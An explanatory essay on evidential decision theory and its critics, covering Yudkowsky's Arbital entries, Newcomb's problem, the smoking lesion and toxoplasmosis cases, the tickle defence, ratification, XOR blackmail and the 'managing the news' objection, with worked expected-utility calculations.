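# Arbital on evidential decision theory and its failures

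## The Arbital page, the evidential rule and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent rates each act by how good an outcome they would expect on learning that they had done it, then picks the act with the highest rating. In its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent rates an act by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the act does not affect. The two rules nearly always lead to the same choice in ordinary life, since most of what an act indicates about the future is also what it causes. They lead to different choices in Newcomblike problems, where one's choice correlates with something it does not physically cause. These problems are named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about its answer.

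Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a one-paragraph entry on EDT, *Evidential decision theories*, for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that has since closed. He defines an evidential theory as one that conditions on possible choices with standard conditional probabilities, the same way one updates on any other evidence. Such a theory recommends the act "which would be the best news" if somebody told you that you had chosen it. Yudkowsky adds that relatively few decision theorists advocate EDT, though some do. He also says that EDT was the original formulation of expected utility and had no name until there were causal theories to contrast it with. He presents no dilemma or argument against EDT in the entry, but refers readers to a guide for those.

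The guide is a set of Arbital pages on logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if settling the output of its own decision algorithm. The landing page had questions about visitors' background and tolerance for mathematics, and there were separate introductions for different audiences. Most of the material on EDT is in two of these, *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* and *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. The second is an acknowledged draft with missing links and diagrams. Yudkowsky never finished the project. The forum LessWrong, which now hosts a copy of the landing page, tells readers that the guide "didn't lead anywhere" and that they should pick whichever introduction they prefer. The entry on EDT is undated, but in a companion entry, *Causal decision theories*,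 Yudkowsky calls CDT the dominant academic view "as of 2016". All of these pages argue from the standpoint of LDT and treat EDT as a rival theory that has already been rejected.

### The formula and where it came from

Written out, the evidential rule is

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Here *a* is an act open to the agent, *o* is a possible outcome, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. P(o | a) is the conditional probability of the outcome given the act, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the act. Σ denotes the sum of the products over every possible outcome. This sum, EU(a), is the act's expected utility, and the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. The rule is undefined for an act the agent is certain not to do, because the act's probability is zero and the division is impossible. *Functional Decision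 Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has the agent leave such acts out of consideration.

This formula does not specify that *a* is something the agent does. Titelbaum illustrates this in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* with a sports fan whose favourite player is returning from injury. The fan has no say in whether the player plays, but can use the same sum to work out whether it would be good or bad news that the player will be on the field tonight, weighing the pleasure of watching against the chance that the injury has not healed. The formula still measures how good the news would be when *a* is one of the agent's own acts.

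Yudkowsky's historical claim, that people first wrote expected utility with this conditional probability in it, does not hold up. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer introduced the idea of utility in the eighteenth century, and when the statistician L. J. Savage gave expected utility a classic formulation in 1954, the probabilities in it were unconditional. Savage divided a decision into acts and states of the world, and weighted the outcome of each act in each state by the agent's plain probability for the state:

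EU(a) = Σ U(a and s) × P(s)

Titelbaum illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%, getting wet has a utility of −10, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a utility of −1. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of −0.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of −3. Both calculations rightly use the same probability of rain, because taking an umbrella has no bearing on the weather.

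Using P(s) causes problems when the probability of the state depends on the act. For example, a student might decide not to study because she reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Savage knew about such cases and required people to frame their decisions with states that are independent of their acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this requirement by replacing P(s) with P(s | a). Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for the student. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Under Jeffrey's rule, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6, so she should study.

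Eleven years after Savage published his formula, Jeffrey proposed the one that later writers labelled evidential, intending it to repair Savage's. Yudkowsky is right that Jeffrey's formula came before CDT and got its label afterwards. A charitable reading of the claim treats Savage's formula as Jeffrey's in the special case where acts and states are probabilistically independent. But that reading assumes one interpretation of Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts. Schwarz points out that the result is EDT if the independence must be probabilistic, and CDT if it must be causal. Savage's formula therefore looks more like a common ancestor of the two theories than an early form of either.

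### Two ways of supposing an act

Causal theorists object that P(o | a) is the wrong probability to use. The guide explains this with two sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy that philosophers have long used for the purpose. The first, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did," is plainly true, because somebody shot Kennedy. The second changes the grammar to "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have," and anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone will reject it.

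To evaluate the first sentence, we imagine learning that the history books are wrong about who killed Kennedy. We raise the small probability we had given that possibility to 1, and in every remaining version of events Kennedy is still dead. To evaluate the second, we imagine the world exactly as it was up to Oswald's decision, change that decision but nothing earlier, and work out what would have happened next. EDT evaluates acts by the first kind of supposition and CDT by the second.

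Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example, in which an agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 in the situation as it actually is, she would have ended up with $99 less.

Without a method for the second kind of supposition, CDT is only an appeal to intuition. The usual method is the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a graph in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and each variable has a rule giving its probability once its direct causes are known. To evaluate do(X = x), one erases the arrows leading into X, sets X to x, and recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

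Pearl's own illustration has the season affecting both rain and a garden sprinkler, and both of those wetting the pavement. Suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season, and that the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of the others. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should raise the probability of the dry season from 50% to 80%. Someone who walks over and turns it on by hand should leave it at 50%, since the hand has replaced the season as the reason the water is flowing. Either way the pavement gets wet. Conditioning corresponds to seeing, and the do-operator to turning the tap. The causal formula is then the evidential one with a single substitution:

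EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(a))

When everything that correlates with an act does so because the act causes it, the two formulas return the same number.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem they don't. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice and gone away, having put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would leave the $1,000 behind. Utility is proportional to money. The four possible payoffs are these:

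| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT conditions on each act in turn. Given that she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Given that she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01:

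EU(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure when they work through EDT. It is a slip, because a few pages later they do the identical sum for their own theory and get $990,000.)

An agent following CDT applies the do-operator. In a causal graph of the problem, her predisposition influences both the prediction and her act, but no arrow runs from the act to the box. Intervening on the act therefore doesn't change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she doesn't need to estimate it.

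The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, as a mildly perceptive acquaintance might be. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing at $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. These are equal when q = 0.5005, so an evidential agent takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. At 51%, she values one-boxing at $510,000 and two-boxing at $491,000.

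Two-boxers have an argument that uses no decision theory. Schwarz imagines a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. If the opaque box is empty, your friend will signal you to take both, so that you at least get the $1,000. If it is full, your friend will give the same signal, so that you get the extra $1,000. You already know what your friend will advise, so you may as well take both boxes without waiting for the signal, or even without having such a friend. A one-boxer has to explain why it makes sense to go against advice that she knows a fully informed friend would give.

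### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers answer by comparing how much money people end up with. Over many rounds with a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up with so much less if two-boxing is the clever choice. The question is hard to dismiss because money is the only goal in the problem.

James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, replied in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) through two characters, Rachel and Irene. A psychologist offers each of them $1,000, having already paid a million into the account of anyone expected to refuse. Irene refuses and has the million, while Rachel accepts and has only the $1,000. When Irene asks why she didn't refuse, Rachel says that she is not the sort of person the psychologist expects to turn money down, so there was never a million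 in her account and $1,000 was the most she could have got whatever she did. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel can happily admit that she does, since it would have been nice if the psychologist had expected her to refuse. But the psychologist formed that opinion days ago, and turning down the $1,000 would have left her with nothing without changing it.

Schwarz makes the same point with an example from air travel. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but nobody concludes that buying a business-class ticket is a way to become rich. On this view, one-boxers did well because the box in front of them was full, and they in effect took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000.

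I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶e̶i̶r̶

 reply to this argument, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward bad reasoning. They describe an "alphabetical" decision rule, which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays only the agents who use it. Nobody should take up the rule on that account. Newcomb's predictor is different, they argue, because she pays no attention to how people reach their decisions and responds only to what she expects them to do. Anyone at all can collect the million by being predictably a one-boxer.

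Whether this answers Rachel depends on what counts as open to her when the offer comes. She did the best she could if her being a taker is by then a fixed fact, like her height, but she could have been rich if it is what she is deciding. EDT doesn't settle that question, since it recommends one-boxing only because of the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it because they treat the prediction and the choice as outputs of the same computation. They also accept the charge that EDT is irrational. They think it gives bad advice in other dilemmas, and EDT agents take both boxes and usually end up poor when the second box is transparent too.

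### How much agreement there is

In the introduction for computer scientists, Yudkowsky writes that the evidential formula is "almost universally agreed to be wrong". The introduction for philosophers says "widely agreed", which is easier to defend. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, show that 39% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward one, and 31% gave some other answer. (A few people endorsed more than one option.) A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes more strongly than their colleagues did.

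These numbers are an imperfect measure of support for EDT, because philosophers can favor one-boxing for reasons unrelated to conditional probability, and some defenders of EDT have developed versions that recommend two-boxing. Still, nearly a third of respondents favor one-boxing, the verdict for which EDT is best known, so that verdict alone is unlikely to have discredited the theory.

EDT also has living academic defenders, including Arif Ahmed, whose *Evidence, Decision and Causality* appeared in 2014. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the debate as ongoing, with several contemporary philosophers leaning toward the evidential side. Part of EDT's appeal is that it relies on conditional probability, which has a one-line definition, rather than causation, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. Bertrand Russell wanted the word "cause"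 removed from philosophy altogether. Schwarz adds a consideration from Jeffrey's theory of value, in which an act's evidential expected utility is how desirable the act is, all things considered. A causal theorist who accepts that theory must hold that a rational agent will sometimes choose the less desirable of two available acts.

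## The smoking lesion, toxoplasmosis and the tickle defence

People disagree too much about Newcomb's problem for it to refute either theory, so critics of EDT have relied on medical cases in which nearly everyone thinks EDT's advice is wrong. The best known is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. Everyone else has a 1% chance. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent who cannot observe whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

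The answer under EDT depends on how closely smoking tracks the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares make the link perfect in their model, so smoking would show the agent that she has the lesion and refraining would show her that she doesn't. An agent following EDT then gets these figures:

EU(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(smoke) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

They match the figures for Newcomb's problem to the dollar. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper saw in 1978 that problems of this kind share Newcomb's structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares simply take their model of Newcomb's problem and change the labels:

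| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking only the opaque box | Refraining |
| Disposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| Prediction of two-boxing | Cancer |
| Opaque box empty | Death |
| Opaque box full | Survival |

An agent following EDT therefore refrains from smoking for the same reason that she one-boxes. An agent following CDT smokes, because smoking doesn't change her chance of cancer and is worth $1,000 to her whatever that chance is. The EDT agent gives up $1,000 without improving her health. She chooses acts for what they indicate rather than what they cause, which the philosopher David Lewis called "managing the news."

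Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who thinks the agent should refrain. Some people outside academic philosophy do defend this view, for example in the forum post *Did EDT get it right all along?*. But they are a small minority, which is why the case has been so influential.

### Solomon, chewing gum and the kitten

The idea goes back to the start of the published debate. Nozick's 1969 article describes a man deciding whether to go to graduate school, who may have inherited a gene that causes both a terrible disease in middle age and a liking for academic life. This class of cases is called Solomon's problem after Gibbard and Harper's version, in which King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this often face revolts, but a lack of charisma causes the revolts and also inclines kings to send for other men's wives. Sending for her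 would be evidence that Solomon will face a revolt, but it would not help cause one.

Readers have trouble with both stories because they contradict what everyone knows. Smoking does cause cancer, and stealing people's spouses does cause resentment. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, cites research showing that people given a logical syllogism often follow common sense to a conclusion that the premises don't support. He therefore used an invented gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, lowering the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among people without it. In this version avoiding gum is actually bad for you. (His overall death rates, 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, can't be right, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. Other numbers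 would make the same point.)

By the time of the guide, Yudkowsky had found another example, the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. It makes infected rats less averse to the smell of cats, so cats are more likely to eat them and pass the parasite on. It also infects humans, and from about 2011 there were reports that it makes them fonder of cats. In *Toxoplasmosis dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2016) warns that these studies "may have failed to replicate" and asks the reader to pretend that they held up. Even so, a parasite that changes its host's tastes is easier to accept than harmless cigarettes.

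In the dilemma, you take part in an experiment. The experimenters tell you about toxoplasmosis and show you a cute kitten that has tested free of it. You can pet the kitten for five minutes or go home. Among earlier subjects, 20% of those who petted the kitten turned out to have a latent infection, compared with 10% of those who refrained. Petting is worth 1,000 units of pleasure, and being infected costs 10,000,000. EDT gives:

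EU(pet) = 1,000 − 0.20 × 10,000,000 = −1,999,000

EU(refrain) = −0.10 × 10,000,000 = −1,000,000

So an evidential agent goes home without petting the kitten. A causal agent pets it, since she either already has the parasite or doesn't, and this kitten can't give it to her.

A much smaller correlation would have the same effect. The pleasure of petting makes up for an added infection risk of at most 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.01 percentage points, so EDT would still advise against petting if the infection rates were 10.02% and 10%. Correlations that small are probably very common, so someone who took this advice literally might have to give up many harmless pleasures.

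CDT also has a problem here, though a milder one. Arbital's introduction for computer scientists gives a version in which being healthy is worth $100, being infected is worth nothing and petting a cat adds $1. You start out 10% confident that you are infected, and someone who saw you pet the cat would put the chance at 20%. CDT uses the 10% for both acts, so it values petting at $91 and not petting at $90. It picks the right act, but people who pet the cat get $81 on average. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison should be $81 against $80.

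Conditioning on petting gives EDT the correct value of $81 for that act, but EDT wrongly values going home at $90 or more, as if going home would make the agent healthier. To get $81 for petting and $80 for going home, the agent has to update on the bad news first and then use the same probability of infection for both acts. Defenders of EDT say that a sensible evidential agent does this.

### The tickle defence

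The tickle defence depends on how the lesion gets people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a craving, which philosophers call a "tickle". People can generally feel their cravings, so someone who notices that she badly wants a cigarette already has any evidence about the lesion that smoking would give her. She can then smoke without getting any further bad news.

The same goes for the kitten. Suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by producing an urge to pet, and 20% of people who feel the urge are infected. A subject who notices it should put her own risk at 20% whether or not she acts on it:

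P(infected | urge and pet) = P(infected | urge and refrain) = 0.20

Petting is then worth −1,999,000 and going home −2,000,000. The difference is the 1,000 units the agent gains from petting, so EDT now recommends petting without the agent having to think about causes.

Not every hidden cause produces a feeling, so the philosopher Ellery Eells developed a more general version of the tickle defence in the early 1980s. As Huttegger explains it, Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that she believes this about herself. Once she knows what she believes and wants, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice. Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle".

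Ahmed's 2014 book uses the tickle defence to answer the medical cases. Bas van Fraassen had suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real choice is then whether to try to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. The only realistic Newcomb problems he accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where neither theory's advice is obviously wrong. If he is right, there is no realistic case in which EDT clearly fails.

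*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on that part of the book, accepts this reply but questions whether agents know their own desires. Decision theory requires people to choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, which they could do without being able to report them. The post describes a gene that gives its carriers a craving so strong that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene but don't know that, and you would mildly enjoy a cigarette. Since all the carriers smoke, refraining would be excellent news, so EDT tells you to refrain. The example works only if you can't tell a mild liking from an overwhelming craving, and people seldom misjudge their own motives by that much.

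Neal challenges the assumption that the cause works through desire. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer. A randomised trial has shown that smoking is harmless, and interviews find no difference between what smokers and non-smokers want or believe. The only remaining explanation is that the lesion affects how people make decisions, so that those who have it tend to reason like causal theorists. Since everyone has the same craving, people can't use it to learn whether they have the lesion. Deciding to smoke is therefore still evidence of having the lesion, and EDT recommends not smoking.

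Ahmed and Eells both considered and rejected this possibility. Ahmed thought it absurd because a lesion that makes people smoke would do so even in people who had never heard of the correlation, and the two theories recommend the same choice for those people. Neal replies that we can just as well imagine that everyone has heard of it. Eells argued that a common cause could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how often careful people get decision theory wrong.

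Neal seems to be right that the case is possible, but it is less damaging to EDT than the original. He presents his view that you should smoke as an intuition, and says that a supporter of EDT might disagree. As in Newcomb's problem, the people in his case differ in how they reason, not in what they want, so anyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem already has grounds for not smoking in Neal's case.

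### Ratification

Jeffrey added his own repair to his theory in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. He separated the final decision from the act, since something might always intervene between the two. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when you suppose that you have finally decided to do it. Jeffrey advised choosing ratifiable acts.

In the kitten case, suppose first that you have decided to go home. Your risk is then 10%, and what you actually do gives no further evidence about it. Going home is worth −1,000,000, but petting the kitten would be worth −999,000, so the decision to go home is not ratifiable. Now suppose that you have decided to pet the kitten. Your risk is then 20%, so petting is worth −1,999,000 and going home is worth −2,000,000. You have no reason to change your mind, so petting is the only ratifiable act.

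Both repairs need the agent to learn from her own deliberation before it ends, and it is hard to say how this works. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) describes Eells's later account, in which she notices which way she is leaning, revises her probabilities, checks whether she still leans that way and repeats this until nothing changes. The blog post on Ahmed's book objects that while she is still unsure whether she will smoke, learning that she will would be further bad news. Once she is certain, it isn't news at all, but then refraining has probability zero and EDT can't assign it a value. Huttegger reports a result by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that the kind of deliberation Eells and Jeffrey had in mind does not reliably make EDT and CDT agree. In Huttegger's own models it does so more often, and the two theories disagree only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in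 carrying out her choices.

### A population of evidential agents

Another defence is that if everyone in the experiment followed EDT, nobody would pet the kitten, so the statistics couldn't show petting correlating with anything. An evidential agent who knows that her fellow evidential agents all go home therefore shouldn't treat going home as a sign of health.

Yudkowsky answers this in the guide. He agrees that for such an agent, going home indicates only the average rate of infection, not the lower rate among ordinary people who refrain. But he says that if she heard she had petted the kitten, she would expect a higher rate than average. Suppose half of all subjects pet the kitten, so the average is 15%. Going home is then worth −1,500,000. If petting still indicates a 20% risk, it is worth −1,999,000, so she still goes home.

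The weak point is the 20% figure, which comes from people who were not following EDT. No evidential agent has ever petted the kitten. If one did, the parasite might have made her act against EDT, which would be evidence that she was infected, or she might have made an arithmetic mistake, which would not be evidence about her health. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why she should assume the parasite was responsible.

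A year later, he and Soares conceded much more to this objection. They write that the probabilities in the smoking lesion mislead the evidential agent, because smoking and the lesion would not be correlated among people like her. For her beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who make decisions differently from her, and the problem also requires that she know neither this nor her own desires. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches a related conclusion with a formal model. If the lesion leaves people's beliefs and decision theories alone, it can affect smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT, since followers of either theory always do what it prescribes. Neal's version avoids this requirement by letting the lesion affect the decision theory.

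*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to a single agent. Not smoking because you dislike tobacco is good news, but not smoking to avoid cancer is neutral, because people who enjoy smoking and give it up get cancer as often as people who carry on. The post concludes that an agent following EDT should ignore cancer when deciding whether to smoke. This works for someone who knows that she enjoys smoking, since her risk is the same either way. Someone who doesn't know could still learn from smoking that she enjoys it, which would be bad news. So the argument depends on the same self-knowledge as the tickle defence.

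### The cost of the repairs

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent who uses Eells's or Jeffrey's repair also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she has decided to take one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. One-boxing therefore fails Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that Eells's repair gives the same result. Whatever the predictor noticed about her must affect her choice through her beliefs and desires, and once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

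Eells and Jeffrey didn't see this as a drawback, because they wanted EDT to agree with CDT in such cases. It is a serious drawback for anyone drawn to EDT by the million dollars. But it doesn't follow that every evidential agent who smokes must also two-box. Ahmed uses the tickle defence in the medical cases and still defends one-boxing. These positions can be combined because a felt craving can account for the whole correlation between smoking and cancer, whereas everyone in Newcomb's problem wants money and the predictor accurately predicts their final choice. The LessWrong post similarly argues that an accurate predictor will have foreseen your choice whatever your reasons for it.

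Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They say they discuss it only for its historical importance, and that EDT can deal with it through the tickle defence and can "rightfully claim abuse". This undercuts their use of the smoking lesion earlier in the paper as independent evidence that EDT is irrational, which is part of their answer to the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

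The concession also matters for the kitten case, which Yudkowsky wrote about in 2016, before the paper came out. Toxoplasmosis has a more believable causal story than the lesion, but the parasite still works by changing what people enjoy, and a subject can notice that she wants to pet a kitten. According to the guide, such cases did much to persuade philosophers to adopt CDT instead of EDT. If the tickle defence succeeds, these cases count only against an evidential agent who ignores what she knows about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares still think EDT is wrong, but they base that judgement on other dilemmas, where they say neither the tickle defence nor ratification helps.

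## Failures that self-knowledge does not repair

The dilemma on which Yudkowsky and Soares lean most heavily is about a letter. In their version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out, works out what the owner would do on receiving a certain letter, and sends it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

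- the rumour is false, and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter
- the rumour is true, and the owner will not pay

The predictor explains all of this in the letter. The guide calls the case the termite dilemma. Academics call it XOR blackmail, where "XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". (It is an odd sort of blackmail, since the predictor threatens nothing and didn't put the termites there.) Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. That leaves four possibilities:

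| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the letter arrives, an owner following EDT conditions on the letter and on each act, and concludes that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses.

EU(pay) = −$1,000

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000

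So an evidential owner pays the $1,000, while an owner following CDT or FDT refuses. The evidential owner would pay even if the predictor were imperfect. For example, if the predictor is right 99% of the time and 1% of houses have termites, an owner who gets the letter and refuses has a 50% chance of termites, while one who pays has a chance of about 0.01%.

### What paying buys

Now compare the two kinds of owner before any letter goes out. Let *p* be the chance of termites, and let the predictor be infallible again. On average they lose:

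Payers: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Refusers: $1,000,000 × p

At p = 1%, payers lose $10,990 and refusers lose $10,000. Payers do worse unless termites are certain.

The difference in average losses between paying and refusing was much larger in the original version of the case. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code asks it for $100 million on the same terms as the termite letter. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

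The tickle defence doesn't help the homeowner, because the predictor's condition concerns what she does, whatever her desires. Even if she knows all her own desires, paying is still evidence of a sound house and refusing is still evidence of termites. Ratification doesn't help either. Suppose she has made a final decision to pay. If she somehow refused, an infallible predictor would have foreseen that too, and the letter would mean she had termites. Paying still looks best, so it is ratifiable.

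That argument works only if the predictor can foresee what the owner will do even when she fails to act on her decision. If the predictor foresees only the decision, an owner who has decided to pay knows that her house is sound and would do better to keep the $1,000, so under Jeffrey's rule she should refuse. Ratification leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem on the same assumption, that the prediction tracks the decision rather than the act, so its failure here depends partly on how Yudkowsky and Soares set up the letter.

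An evidentialist can also argue that the owner should pay. Among people who receive the letter, payers never have termites and refusers always do. The owner knows she has received it, so on this view she should compare herself with these people, rather than rely on an average that includes households with no letter. One-boxers in the ordinary Newcomb's problem also compare people who share their evidence, and there nobody has seen inside the box.

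But the payers who get letters do well only because the predictor has selected them. Among 10,000 payers, the 100 with termites get no letter, and the other 9,900 get letters and pay a total of $9.9 million. Among 10,000 refusers, only the 100 with termites get letters. Both groups have 100 infested houses, so paying makes letters more common without reducing termites.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, is mildly inclined to prefer EDT to CDT but finds this case "pretty solidly damning". If the predictor tried it every day, an owner who follows EDT would get many letters, and far fewer if she stopped paying. But EDT gives her no reason to stop once she has each letter in hand.

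Carlsmith tests whether the owner's mistake is trying to influence something that has already happened, using a more aggressive predictor who writes to everyone once a year. If she predicts that you will pay $1,000, she leaves your house alone, and if she predicts that you won't, she infests it before you read the letter. Paying is again too late to change anything, but causal agents ignore the letter and get termites every year, while evidential agents pay and never do. Carlsmith finds paying more reasonable here, and most one-boxers probably would too. Their objection to paying in the original case has to be that it only changes who gets a letter.

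### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

An evidential agent could avoid paying by deciding before the letter arrives. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, describes an "updateless" form of EDT, in which the agent uses EDT once, at the start of its existence, to choose a policy that specifies an act for each thing it might observe. Before any letter arrives, learning that you are the sort of owner who would pay is no evidence about termites. At p = 1%, a policy of paying is therefore worth −$10,990 and one of refusing is worth −$10,000, so the agent chooses to refuse and does so when the letter comes. Demski concludes that the termite dilemma is no reason to favour CDT over EDT, since agents following either theory should choose policies anyway.

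This changes the theory, because the agent now refuses while knowing that refusing is terrible news. Ordinary EDT's recommendations conflict over time. An owner following it would pay up to $990 before the letter to bind herself to refuse, then up to $999,000 after the letter to be free of that commitment.

Demski also describes a case that choosing a policy doesn't fix. Half of a population of robots love smoking, half don't, and no robot can tell which kind it is. A hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. Smoke-lovers following EDT hardly ever smoke, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter will destroy them. Moving the decision earlier makes no difference, since the robots already know so little that knowing less wouldn't help. But these robots lack self-knowledge, and Demski admits that they are badly designed. A robot that could feel its own craving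 would have the tickle defence.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that EDT might get closer to policy choice without any amendment. If the predictor simulates the agent, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless". How much this helps depends on the predictor, who might instead work from notes about her past behaviour.

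### A better case of managing the news

Lewis accused EDT of managing the news because of its advice in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose a poor example. Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box, and some theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to good news. These include FDT and cohesive decision theory, on which you should do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the start of your life. One-boxing alone therefore doesn't show that someone is behaving like an ostrich.

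In their own example, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell with a light that flashes green for heads and red for tails, with 90% accuracy. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time. He has just seen red and must decide whether to pay.

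If he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may be seeing red only because he rigged the device in the first, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate exactly, his chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture much more than losing a dollar.

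Paying does not affect the coin. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they have less money. Paying only makes them see red more often, so each red light is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the question "Why aren't you rich?" now counts against EDT. They think the termite dilemma also supports Lewis's charge, but that John's case supports it more strongly because it involves no uncanny predictor and John tampers with the signal himself.

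The exact figure comes from a version with a bright light in one round and a dim one in the other. The difference in brightness is there because some philosophers reject the simpler calculation. They think that learning "I see red now" should tell John only that he sees red at least once. There is also a version with twins for readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality.

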